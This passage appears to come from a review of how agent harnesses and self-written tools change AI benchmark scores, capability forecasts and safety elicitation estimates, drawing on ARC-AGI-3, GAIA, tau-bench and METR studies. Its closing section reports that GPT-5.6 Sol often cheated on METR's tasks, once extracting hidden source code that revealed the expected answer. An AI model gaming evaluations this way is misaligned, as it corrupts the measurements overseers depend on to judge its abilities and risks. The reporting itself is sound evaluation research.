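It is less clear whether a finished set of aids helps in a new run. The main text of *Continual Harness* reports that Red runs which inherited aids and kept refining them beat fresh runs at every milestone. An appendix contradicts this, reporting that the agents abandoned the inherited sub-agents for new ones that worked less well and eventually fell behind even the minimal harness. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the Red runs can't support a claim either way.

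### Solvers for unfamiliar games

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to discover a game's rules before it can write a program that uses them. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra the PRO-LONG harness, with its searchable log and a sandbox for running code, and Astra wrote a different set of tools for each game.

In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then wrote a second with rules for combat and a third that modelled patrols, since a safe route may become unsafe as the guards move. A fourth script compared Astra's predictions with what happened in the game. Without this comparison, a mistake about how the patrols move would have produced a wrong route with no sign of the error.

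Astra may not have needed these programs, because it scored up to 99.9% on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter, which can't run code. Still, a general code tool was enough for it to write its own pathfinder, simulator and checker.

Strands Agents, which makes the software behind Claude Opus 5's 99.95% run, reports that Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 public games. The number of scripts alone is a poor guide to how well an agent plays. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) analysed this run and six others, and the run with the most scripts, 1,274, used a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, and scored only 8.39%.

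Unlike Voyager, the agents did not build up a library. Scripts called other scripts 630 times across the seven runs, but only 33 of those calls were to a script from an earlier level. After a change of level, the agents never used, copied or rewrote 74% of the scripts they had written before it. Most scripts contained details such as the size of the current board, so they stopped working when the level changed. When Opus 5 rewrote a script, it tended to keep the rules of the game and replace the layout. It could discard scripts without losing the evidence behind them, because that evidence was still in the log.

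In a follow-up post, also titled *Continual Harness*, Karten (2026) tested the system on the same games with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Saved skills mattered much more in this test, producing 62% of the agent's actions. The two findings are more compatible than they seem, because one skill can produce many actions and an agent can reuse it within a single level, which Wu and colleagues also saw often. Continual Harness also has dedicated tools for saving and running skills, which make reuse easier.

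Continual Harness scored 20.54% and cost $774. Hermes, another harness that lets an agent save skills, scored 8.25% with the same model and cost $5,674. Its agent used 86% of its tool calls to run code and only 0.07% to save skills or memories, so it kept rewriting the same kinds of program. Part of the cost difference, though, comes from the stopping rules. Continual Harness stopped work on a level after five times the human number of actions, while Hermes could go on for much longer. A level finished in 15 times the human number earns less than half a percent, so Hermes's extra actions raised its cost but barely raised its score.

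### Automated harness search

Another approach is to have a model revise a harness over many attempts and then use the best version. Any improvement may come from the extra attempts rather than the revisions. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench with three models and five attempts per task. With access to the tests, five independent attempts solved 82.0% of tasks at least once, and five attempts that each built on the last solved 87.1%. Revising one shared harness between attempts solved 79.0%. Revising a separate harness for each task solved 85.6%, slightly less than building on the previous attempt.

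They also split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a final harness, and 34 held-out tasks. The average score on the held-out tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search.

The result was very different on ARC-AGI-3. Wang and colleagues gave agents an already well-developed harness and varied what the agents could change while playing, with the same limit of 2,000 actions.

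| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the harness | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and automatic actions | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The agents wrote tools that compared frames, recorded how game states connected and marked routes. Scores on single games are too noisy to interpret. On m0r0, for example, Terra scored 71.8 with the fixed harness, 8.8 when it could edit its memory and 100 when it could edit everything. But both averages rose by about 80% from the fixed harness to full editing, which is much harder to attribute to luck.

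Wang and colleagues suggest that a better harness can add little on Terminal-Bench, because a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve. The games, by contrast, have unfamiliar rules and give frequent feedback. The agents were also adapting to the specific game they were playing, so these gains don't show that the resulting harness would help elsewhere.

A search can produce a harness that transfers if the original is bad enough. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon revised a simple coding harness for the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Flash's success rate on held-out tasks rose from 5% to 40%. One addition stopped the agent from finishing until it had changed a file, the code had compiled and a test run had succeeded. The starting harness in the Terminal-Bench experiment already solved about two thirds of its tasks, so it probably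 had fewer such gaps.

### Writing an aid and using it

The watcher in 2025 doubted that models could diagnose their own failures. Later evidence suggests that writing useful advice is often the easier part. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write harness updates from records of earlier work, then tested the updates on the same set of agents. The best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and their ranking varied by benchmark. On one task, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the far stronger Claude Opus 4.6 wrote almost the same procedure, and either version turned Opus 4.6's partial failure into a success. The study found no sign that stronger models consistently wrote better updates, but many of the average gains were only a few points, so it could have missed small differences between writers.

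The models varied much more in how much they benefited. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points using skills from its most helpful writer, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Opus 4.6 had less room to improve. Qwen3-32B had plenty, but it loaded the saved skills only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models, and followed them less closely as a task went on.

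*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) seems to contradict this, since weaker models benefited from skills more consistently than strong ones. But the tester put the skill directly into the prompt and the model answered in a single call, so it couldn't fail to load the skill or stop following it partway through a long task. Skills written by models often did better than skills written by people.

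Self-written advice can still do harm. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) paired different skill writers and users, and the model-written skills lowered performance in 25% of the pairings.

### What a test has to allow for

An agent with a general code tool can replace many specialized aids, so an ablation may show little change even when the aid it removes is useful. If a tester removes a pathfinder but leaves Python in place, the agent may write another one. Gemini wrote its own route finders in Yellow Legacy after Zhang removed the ready-made one, and Opus 5 presumably edited files through the shell when it lost its editing tools.

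Testing a model without tools leaves out any aids it could have written for itself. If people will use the model with a shell, a test of the system should include one and allow enough time to build and repair tools. The Continual Harness runs lasted up to 24 hours, and a half-hour test would have missed much of what those agents built. The tester should also report whether an agent began with aids from earlier runs, since starting with them amounts to having practiced.

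Even the minimal harness in the Pokémon experiments included a text map that people had programmed using data from the game's memory. The agents already had this map when they improved their navigation, so the experiments don't show that they could have made up for poor vision by themselves.

### When a self-made aid entrenches a mistake

During the Yellow Legacy run, Gemini decided to travel to the Power Plant with Fly, a move that takes the player to certain places listed on a menu. It kept overshooting its choice in another menu, so it deleted an old tool and wrote a new one to handle the Fly menu. It also wrote itself a note to use the new tool and "trust its output".

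The tool never ran because the harness required Gemini to put the word "tool" in its list of buttons, and Gemini put "Down" there instead, so the harness pressed Down. Gemini took the button press as the tool's recommendation and sent the same request 842 times. The loop lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. During it, Gemini did a self-assessment that mentioned confirmation bias, then continued as before. Gemini stopped only when the menu came back round to its starting point, which showed that the Power Plant wasn't on the list.

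Telling models to trust the location tag in Pokémon Red had helped them, because the tag came straight from the game's memory. In its note, Gemini gave the same authority to something it had never tested. The episode also partly supports the watcher's doubt from April, since Gemini could write a tool but was bad at noticing that the tool wasn't working.

A correct aid can also become wrong when the situation changes. In m0r0, the direction that moves the two blocks together reverses on level 5 and again on level 6. Wu and colleagues found that Opus 5 carried the level 4 direction into level 5 in all three runs. In two runs, it then rewrote its program to take the direction as an input each time, and it settled level 6 within a few actions. In the third, it only changed the stored value, which was wrong again on level 6.

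The agents' notes were harder to repair than their programs, because the agents added corrections without removing the old claims. In one game, Opus 5 rejected a correct description of the player in favor of a wrong one and later returned to the first, but left both in the file. It could tell which was right only by going back to the log.

Developers have started to build in protections. For ARC-AGI-3, Karten added a rating to each memory, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for something the agent has confirmed repeatedly. *Prime Agent* (2026), a later harness that adopts Continual Harness, records the reason for each edit and its intended effect, and can restore an earlier version. Neither protection would have stopped the Power Plant loop unless something had revealed that the tool wasn't running. A check like Astra's fourth script might have revealed this, because the new tool would have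 produced no output to compare with the game.

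## How much the harness changes a score

Leaderboards usually list agents by model name, but every score also depends on the harness. On coding tasks, switching between established harnesses often makes little difference to strong models' scores. On other tasks, the effect can be much larger and can change which model ranks first.

### Five models and three harnesses on GAIA

GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants. Answering one may require searching the web, reading an attached file or running a calculation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) tested five models on 53 questions from the easiest level (Level 1) and 86 from the next (Level 2), with three attempts at each question. Starace registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

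Each model worked in three harnesses:

- In ReAct, one model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- In Planner-Actor-Rater, one call writes a plan, another carries it out, and a third decides whether the answer needs more work.
- In Planner-then-Executor, one call writes a plan without using tools, and a fresh call follows it.

The same model filled every role within a run. The questions, the scoring program and the number of attempts stayed the same throughout. Private reasoning was off for all five models, so the results may not carry over to normal use. These are the Level 2 scores:

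| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-Executor | Gap, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 |

A different model came first in each harness. Opus was third with ReAct, more than 20 points behind GPT-5.5, and first with Planner-Actor-Rater.

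The table leaves out attempts that ended in a software fault, which affected only the Claude models and only in the two planning harnesses. If these attempts count as failures, Opus scores 69.8% with Planner-Actor-Rater, its gap shrinks to 14.0 points, and GPT-5.5 leads in two of the three harnesses. Gemini leads with Planner-then-Executor either way. The fault arose after compaction had removed web addresses from the history, so it probably affected long, difficult attempts more often. Leaving those attempts out may therefore overstate Opus's scores, but counting them all as failures understates them. The leads are only four to seven points, and with 86 questions each score is uncertain by about seven or eight points in either direction, so the changes of leader could be due to chance. Opus's improvement over ReAct is too large to be explained that way.

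Starace had also meant to give all three harnesses the same tools, but the ReAct runs used a web browser, while the planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's scores differ by only 1.3 points between the two planning harnesses, which had identical tools, so most of its 28-point gap may come from the tools rather than from planning or checking. The structure clearly mattered for two other models, but in opposite directions. Gemini scored 10.9 points higher with Planner-then-Executor, and Haiku scored 26.2 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater.

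Starace expected stronger models to depend less on the harness. The Claude models fitted this prediction on Level 1, where the gaps between harnesses were 25.0 points for Haiku, 13.4 for Sonnet and 2.9 for Opus, but not on Level 2. Opus scored above 80% on Level 1 in every harness, which left little room for a better harness to raise its score. A strong model can therefore look insensitive to its harness because the test is easy.

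A good harness was not necessarily expensive. Gemini's best combination on Level 2 was also the cheapest of all, at about $0.23 per correct answer. Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater cost $0.97 for each, even excluding the faulty attempts.

### Would another harness give the same ranking?

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a group at Princeton University, tests models in two or three harnesses on each of nine benchmarks. Some of the gaps between harnesses are large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a set of 50 coding tasks with SWE-agent and 34% with the leaderboard's general-purpose harness.

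In October 2026, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used 29,923 runs from this leaderboard to estimate where the variation in scores comes from. Their statistical model treats the chance of solving a task as the result of several influences:

- how hard the task is
- how good the model is in general
- how good the harness is in general
- how well this model suits this task
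- how well this harness suits this task
- how well this model and this harness suit each other
- everything left over, including luck

A hard task lowers every model's chances and a good harness raises them, so neither changes the models' ranking if all the models face the same conditions. The ranking can change when a harness suits some models better than others.

To measure this, Hardy and colleagues define inter-scaffold reliability. Suppose that the same models attempt the same tasks in two harnesses. Let *C* be the variance in the models' scores that both harnesses reproduce, and *D* the variance that is specific to one harness. The coefficient is

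*C* / (*C* + *D*).

A coefficient *ρ* of 1 means both harnesses rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The estimates were lowest for OnlineMind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, and highest for CORE-Bench Hard, where they reproduce results from scientific papers using the original code. The last column gives the chance that two randomly chosen models keep the same order when the harness changes. It is calculated as 1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*)/π, which assumes normally distributed scores.

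| Benchmark | Coefficient | 95% interval | Chance that two models keep their order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineMind2Web | 0.151 | 0.004 to 0.577 | 55% (50% to 70%) |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.852 | 0.631 to 0.947 | 82% (72% to 90%) |

On OnlineMind2Web, the ranking in one harness may predict the ranking in another little better than chance. The intervals are wide because the leaderboard used only two harnesses for OnlineMind2Web and three for CORE-Bench Hard, too few to say much about harnesses in general. But the intervals don't overlap, so the two benchmarks probably differ. The coefficients also depend on which models are compared, because even a small harness effect can reorder models of similar ability.

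Adding tasks would hardly help, since the extra tasks would only measure the same two harnesses more precisely. OnlineMind2Web already has 300 tasks, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number would raise the reliability of its model ranking from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would help much more, raising the projected reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

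Rankings of complete systems were far more reliable, at 0.935 or above on every benchmark. A leaderboard can therefore show fairly reliably which system did best without showing which model is best.

### Equal averages, different tasks

A model can get the same average score in two harnesses but very different results on individual tasks. In this invented example, one model attempts the same six tasks in each of two harnesses.

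| Task | Harness with a browser | Harness with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Find a shop's opening hours | Solved | Failed |
| Compare two hotels' prices | Solved | Failed |
| Name the capital of Peru | Solved | Solved |
| Add up a long spreadsheet | Failed | Solved |
| Count the words in 200 files | Failed | Solved |
| Identify a bird from a blurred photo | Failed | Failed |
| Total | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

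The choice of harness changed the outcome on four of the six tasks, even though the totals were tied. The Python harness is clearly the better choice for an accountant, and a harness with both tools might solve five of the six. The tie also depends on the mix of tasks, so one more spreadsheet task would put the Python harness ahead.

Something similar seems to happen on the real leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the harness than with the model, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

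Whether the harness matters more than the model depends on which harnesses and models are compared. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more on long tasks when the models are comparably strong. In their test of three models on 100 coding tasks, changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model moved the score by 2.5 to 5.0. But they picked models with similar scores and built deliberately different harnesses, from a minimal loop to one that checked its own work and could return to an earlier state. With a much weaker model in the group, or three good harnesses, the result could easily have been the opposite. Hardy and colleagues compared the general effects of models and harnesses across the leaderboard and found no sign that the effects of one varied more than those of the other.

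### What 15 tasks can show

In tau-bench, an agent handles customer service requests from a simulated customer, and the tester can choose among four built-in harnesses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the same 15 retail tasks, changing only the harness for each. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.667 with the tool-calling harness to 0.400 with ReAct.

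The difference of 0.267 amounts to four tasks, since GPT-4o solved ten with tool-calling and six with ReAct. It solved six tasks only with tool-calling and two only with ReAct. If the harness made no difference and each of these eight tasks was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. The difference is also the largest of several in the experiment, and the largest of many noisy differences tends to be an overestimate.

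The scores are noisy. When the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. They therefore present the results as rough estimates. ReAct did give the lowest score for all three models, which is slightly stronger evidence than any single comparison. If GPT-4o had shown the same pattern over 45 tasks, solving 18 only with tool-calling and six only with ReAct, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

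### Harnesses and measured safety

Safety tests often put questions to a bare model, but many people use models inside a harness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models directly and in three harnesses to find out whether the scores carry over. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The analysis includes 60,112 answers.

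On average, ReAct and a harness with a critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. The third harness, map-reduce, lowered the share by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call and combines the answers.

Map-reduce also often changed the question. Most of the tests were multiple choice, but the split usually removed the answer options from every call except the last, so the earlier calls received an open-ended question. In another experiment, Gringras compared the two formats on the same questions, and the open-ended versions scored 4.8 points higher on bias and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy. When the format stayed the same, a harness that sent the whole question to three calls and combined their answers had almost no effect. On multiple-choice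 questions, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 with or without this harness.

Much of the apparent effect of map-reduce may therefore come from the change of format. This doesn't fully explain the effect, because open-ended questions scored higher on bias and sycophancy, so dropping the options should have raised those scores. The loss may occur in the last call, which has to match open-ended answers to a fixed list of options. Also, a program scored the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the gap between formats may come from the difference in scoring.

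The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer can't assume that a harness that is harmless for one model will be harmless for another.

These tests are weak evidence about agents that take actions, such as sending emails or deleting files. Each question needed only an answer, and the models called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs.

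### Disclosure, a standard harness or the best one

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card". The card would list the agent's tools, its limits on steps and time, how it handles a long history, when it retries, how it checks its work, what it logs and what it needs permission to do. A reader could then tell whether two scores came from comparable conditions. The card wouldn't show how many points a difference in harness was worth, so they recommend measuring that by running at least two models in each of two harnesses.

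Testing every model in one standard harness shows which model does better under those conditions. This takes few resources, and nobody can gain an advantage by building a better harness. Epoch AI, a research organisation, recommends mini-SWE-agent as the standard harness for coding tasks. But a standard harness may suit some models better than others, as the changes of leader on GAIA suggest. ARC Prize now publishes scores from two harnesses.

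A standard harness can also do so much that it hides the differences between models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found an extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from an unreliable service. The original harness automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On one task, seven models submitted exactly the same data. When the models had to do these steps themselves, four still got everything right, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and two scored zero.

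Testing each model in its best harness instead measures what the model can achieve with good support. The result depends on how much effort the testers put into finding that harness. According to Starace, METR, which measures how long a task agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and less on the others. A fair comparison would put similar effort into each model's harness.

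Reporting only the highest score from several harnesses also exaggerates how well the model performs with the chosen one. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving any task in each of five harnesses. If the tester runs 50 tasks in each and reports the best score, that score will average about 58%. Testers can avoid this by reporting the chosen harness's score on held-out tasks.

A company that has already chosen a harness doesn't need these comparisons, because it can run the candidate models in that harness on tasks like its own.

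## Allowing for future aids in forecasts and safety assessments

A company can test a model in the harness it has already chosen, but someone deciding whether a model is safe to release has to allow for harnesses that other people will choose, including some that don't exist yet. Changing two harness settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, with the same weights. If a developer had released a model because it couldn't do some dangerous task, a similar change could show that judgement to be wrong without any new training.

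Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and the harness. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score they measured and the score better elicitation would have produced. A safety assessor has to estimate both the gap on the day of the test and how far it will widen as people invent new aids.

### Converting gains into training compute

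Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first systematic estimate of what such improvements are worth. They sorted the improvements, which they call post-training enhancements, into five types:

- tools, such as a calculator or a web browser
- prompting, such as showing the model a few solved examples
- scaffolding, meaning programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass work between copies of it
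- solution choice, where the model writes many answers and something selects one
- data, meaning better material for further training

This category is broader than external aids, because the data methods and some of the tool methods change the model's weights. Toolformer, for instance, needed extra training to use its calculator.

Five points on a mathematics test may represent more or less progress than five points on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. This is the computation it would take to train a model that matches the enhanced model's score without the enhancement, divided by the computation used to train the enhanced model.

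They relied on published results in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, and ran no experiments of their own. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the enhancement was therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Another model wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a trained verifier picked the best. This model beat one that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, but answering each problem took about 200 times as much compute as before.

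Most of the enhancements helped more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would, and many helped more than a 20-fold increase would. Epoch AI's summary of the study, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gives the headline range as 5 to 20 times. Any extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original training run. Far more people can therefore afford to enhance a leading model than to train one, and a law that covers only large training runs would miss most of the people who can enhance one.

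### Why the figure depends on the test

When no convenient pair of models exists, evaluators have to estimate the compute-equivalent gain from the trend in scores as training compute grows. Suppose a score rises by 10 points each time compute increases tenfold, and an aid adds 7 points. The aid then improves the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^0.7, or about five. In general, if the aid adds *g* points and a tenfold increase in compute adds *s*, the compute-equivalent gain is 10^(*g*/*s*).

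The same 7 points can be worth almost any amount of compute, depending on how much larger models improve on that test:

| Points added by ten times the compute | Compute-equivalent gain of a 7-point aid |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 2 | about 3,200 |

A huge figure may therefore mean only that extra training compute barely helps. Davidson and colleagues encountered this problem with Minerva, a model that Google had trained further on carefully cleaned scientific text. Using a trend line, they estimated a gain of 5 on a set of school mathematics problems and 1,700 on a harder set called MATH. Adding voting among many answers raised the MATH estimate to 1.2 million. They considered some of these estimates implausibly high.

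The measure doesn't work when no model could do the task without the aid. For example, more training won't let a model book a flight without a booking tool, so no value of *C*′ exists. Assessors therefore can't use the measure on many of the agent harnesses they would most like to measure, unless they compare two harnesses that both make the task possible.

The gain also depends on the size of the model. Step-by-step reasoning usually helps large models more than small ones, so an estimate from a small model could be too low for a larger successor. It is also easy to overestimate the gain. The first estimate for step-by-step reasoning, above 9 on many tests, relied on a large model trained on too little data for its size, and data from other models gave much lower figures. Researchers also tend to publish tests on which their methods do well.

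### Several aids at once

If two aids each add 7 points and fix different failures, together they might add 14. In the example above, that is equivalent to using about 25 times the compute (10^1.4), the product of the two aids' separate compute multipliers. If they mostly fix the same failures, they might add only 9 points, equivalent to about eight times the compute. Notes and retained reasoning probably overlapped like this in ARC-AGI-3.

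Lifland, Becker and Campos wrote *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, to estimate how fast the combined gain grows. They were mainly concerned with models whose weights have leaked or are public, since anyone can keep adding aids to those. They collected gains published up to late 2023, reduced many of them to suit an imaginary "average task", and reached a total for each type: 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools.

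Multiplying the five totals would give a combined gain of about 860 million, which nobody should believe. Lifland and colleagues instead counted the largest total in full and gave each of the others a smaller exponent than the one before, using powers of 0.6:

169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 45,000.

They applied this formula to successive dates and found that the combined gain had grown about tenfold a year. The value 0.6 was a judgement, and values from 0.3 to 0.8 give growth of about four to 40 times a year.

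Little evidence was available for choosing among these values, and one of the few relevant results suggests that aids can combine very well. On a test of questions that need several facts, ReAct added 9 points to GPT-3.5's score and a search method called LATS added 39. Together they added 49, slightly more than the sum of their separate gains.

Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously, because many of the inputs were guesses and later methods often used more computation. They also expect diminishing returns for any single model. No harness is likely to make GPT-2 as good at competitive programming as GPT-4. They recommend that forecasters mostly use test scores instead of compute-equivalent gains, which seems right for forecasts over several years. The measure is still useful for comparing two aids on one test, where the trend with compute is the same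 for both.

### Forecasts with weak and strong elicitation

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast scores directly. For their low-elicitation case, they ran 17 models on coding and cybersecurity tests with one simple harness, which had a shell, Python and a file editor. For the high-elicitation case, they added the best results from public leaderboards, where developers had often built harnesses specifically for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

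They then projected both cases forward. They used a straight line to relate each leading model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and an S-shaped curve to relate that rating to the test score. For January 2026, this gave 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. The high-elicitation forecast reached 90% around March 2026, and the low-elicitation forecast reached it in January 2028. By this estimate, better elicitation raised scores as much as almost two years of progress in the models would.

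The low forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 80.9% in Anthropic's own harness, a gap of about four points instead of the predicted 33. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for models trained to reason at length before answering. Developers had probably trained models to do some of what elaborate harnesses used to provide.

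A forecaster who adds the 29-point gap to every future score would therefore overestimate strong coding models. But the gap won't necessarily shrink elsewhere, as Starace concluded from the large harness effects on the harder GAIA questions. A gap may also be small because few people have worked on harnesses for the test. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the two forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, and Pimpale and colleagues think this is because developers had put far less effort into its harnesses.

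### Out-of-date evidence in published papers

Assessors also rely on published tests, many of which use models that were already behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured this lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across 12,668 papers, the median lag at the estimated time of testing was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was growing by 4.07 points a year. An earlier version of the audit, cited by Starace, covered 4,766 papers and found a lag of 10.85 points.

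Most papers don't state when the tests took place, so the audit often had to estimate the date. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known index score, the median lag was only 3.52 points. The larger figure may therefore be partly due to errors in the estimated dates, though researchers who record their dates may also be more careful about which models they test.

The index measures the model and not the harness, but the audit also found that papers reported elicitation poorly. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A policymaker who reads that AI can't do a task may be reading about an old model with no tools and reasoning switched off. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so they can't tell how many negative results a better system would reverse.

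Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how shortfalls could compound. If nine aspects of a test, such as the model, tools and prompt, each retain 90% of the best possible performance, only 39% of that performance remains. This calculation assumes that the shortfalls are independent, which they acknowledge is a simplification. It has the same weakness as multiplying compute-equivalent gains, because fixing one shortfall can make up for another.

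### METR's procedure for elicitation

METR (2024) published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work. The evaluator first gives the model good tools and any basic training it still needs in following instructions. They then study its failures on development tasks, improve the harness or train the model further, and run the model on separate test tasks. The evaluator counts failures on the test tasks differently depending on their cause.

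| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fixes it and runs the task again, or counts a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on the development tasks, but counts any failure on the test tasks |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step and runs out of tokens | Chooses one of the two treatments above |

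METR also treats refusals as spurious, since they aren't evidence that the model lacks the ability. The final score is thus partly a projection.

METR called the categories informed guesses and had not tested them experimentally. Whether a failure looks real depends partly on which aids the evaluator already knows about, and one of METR's 2024 examples of a real failure now looks doubtful. The example was the difficulty of fitting everything learned on a long task into the context window. But GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose by more than 35 points when the harness kept more of the model's work. An evaluator who had seen only the lower score might have counted many of the failures as limits of the model.

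At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR suggests checking this later by asking another team to try. The evaluators also declare that their safety margin, or buffer, is sufficient. This is the gap a developer keeps between a model's measured ability and the level considered dangerous.

In a companion protocol, METR (2024) recommends adjusting the measured score for future elicitation before comparing it with a threshold. Suppose a developer would restrict any model that could solve half of a set of dangerous tasks, and a new model solves 38%. If new aids might add 8 points before the next test, the adjusted score is 46% and the developer would not restrict the model. If they might add 29 points, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the adjusted score is 67% and the developer would restrict it.

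### What METR's own improvements added

The figure of 8 points comes from an experiment in which METR (2024) ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. With a basic harness, the raw model succeeded 5% of the time. After OpenAI's further training, it succeeded 30% of the time, a gain of 26 points by METR's unrounded figures. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

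OpenAI's further training added about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 26 points on these tasks, METR's 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(8/26), or about 2. This estimate is rough, because OpenAI has not published the compute figures and the two models differ in other ways, but it is well below the range of 5 to 20. One likely reason is that METR started with a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions and use tools.

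METR's estimate could be too high or too low. METR chose some tasks because an agent could sometimes do them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. But it also had only limited access for training the model, left many obvious techniques untried, and did not focus on dangerous abilities. OpenAI had probably worked less on those abilities, so they may have had more room to improve.

Critics later suspected that METR was underestimating models by not using the harnesses that developers sell. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR compared Claude Code with its own simple ReAct harness for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with a harness called Triframe for GPT-5. Triframe generates several possible actions, has other calls to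 the model rate them, and carries out the one rated highest.

Neither commercial harness did detectably better. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Allowing Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its preliminary result. The commercial harnesses may have been at a disadvantage because they are designed for use with a person present. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended a run by offering to do more work, although no user was there to respond.

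This is good evidence that METR had not missed a large, readily available improvement on software tasks for these two models. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of task, and comparing existing harnesses cannot measure the effect of one that nobody has built.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of measurement

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, and METR reports results with its ReAct harness. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with that harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted cheating attempts.

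| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
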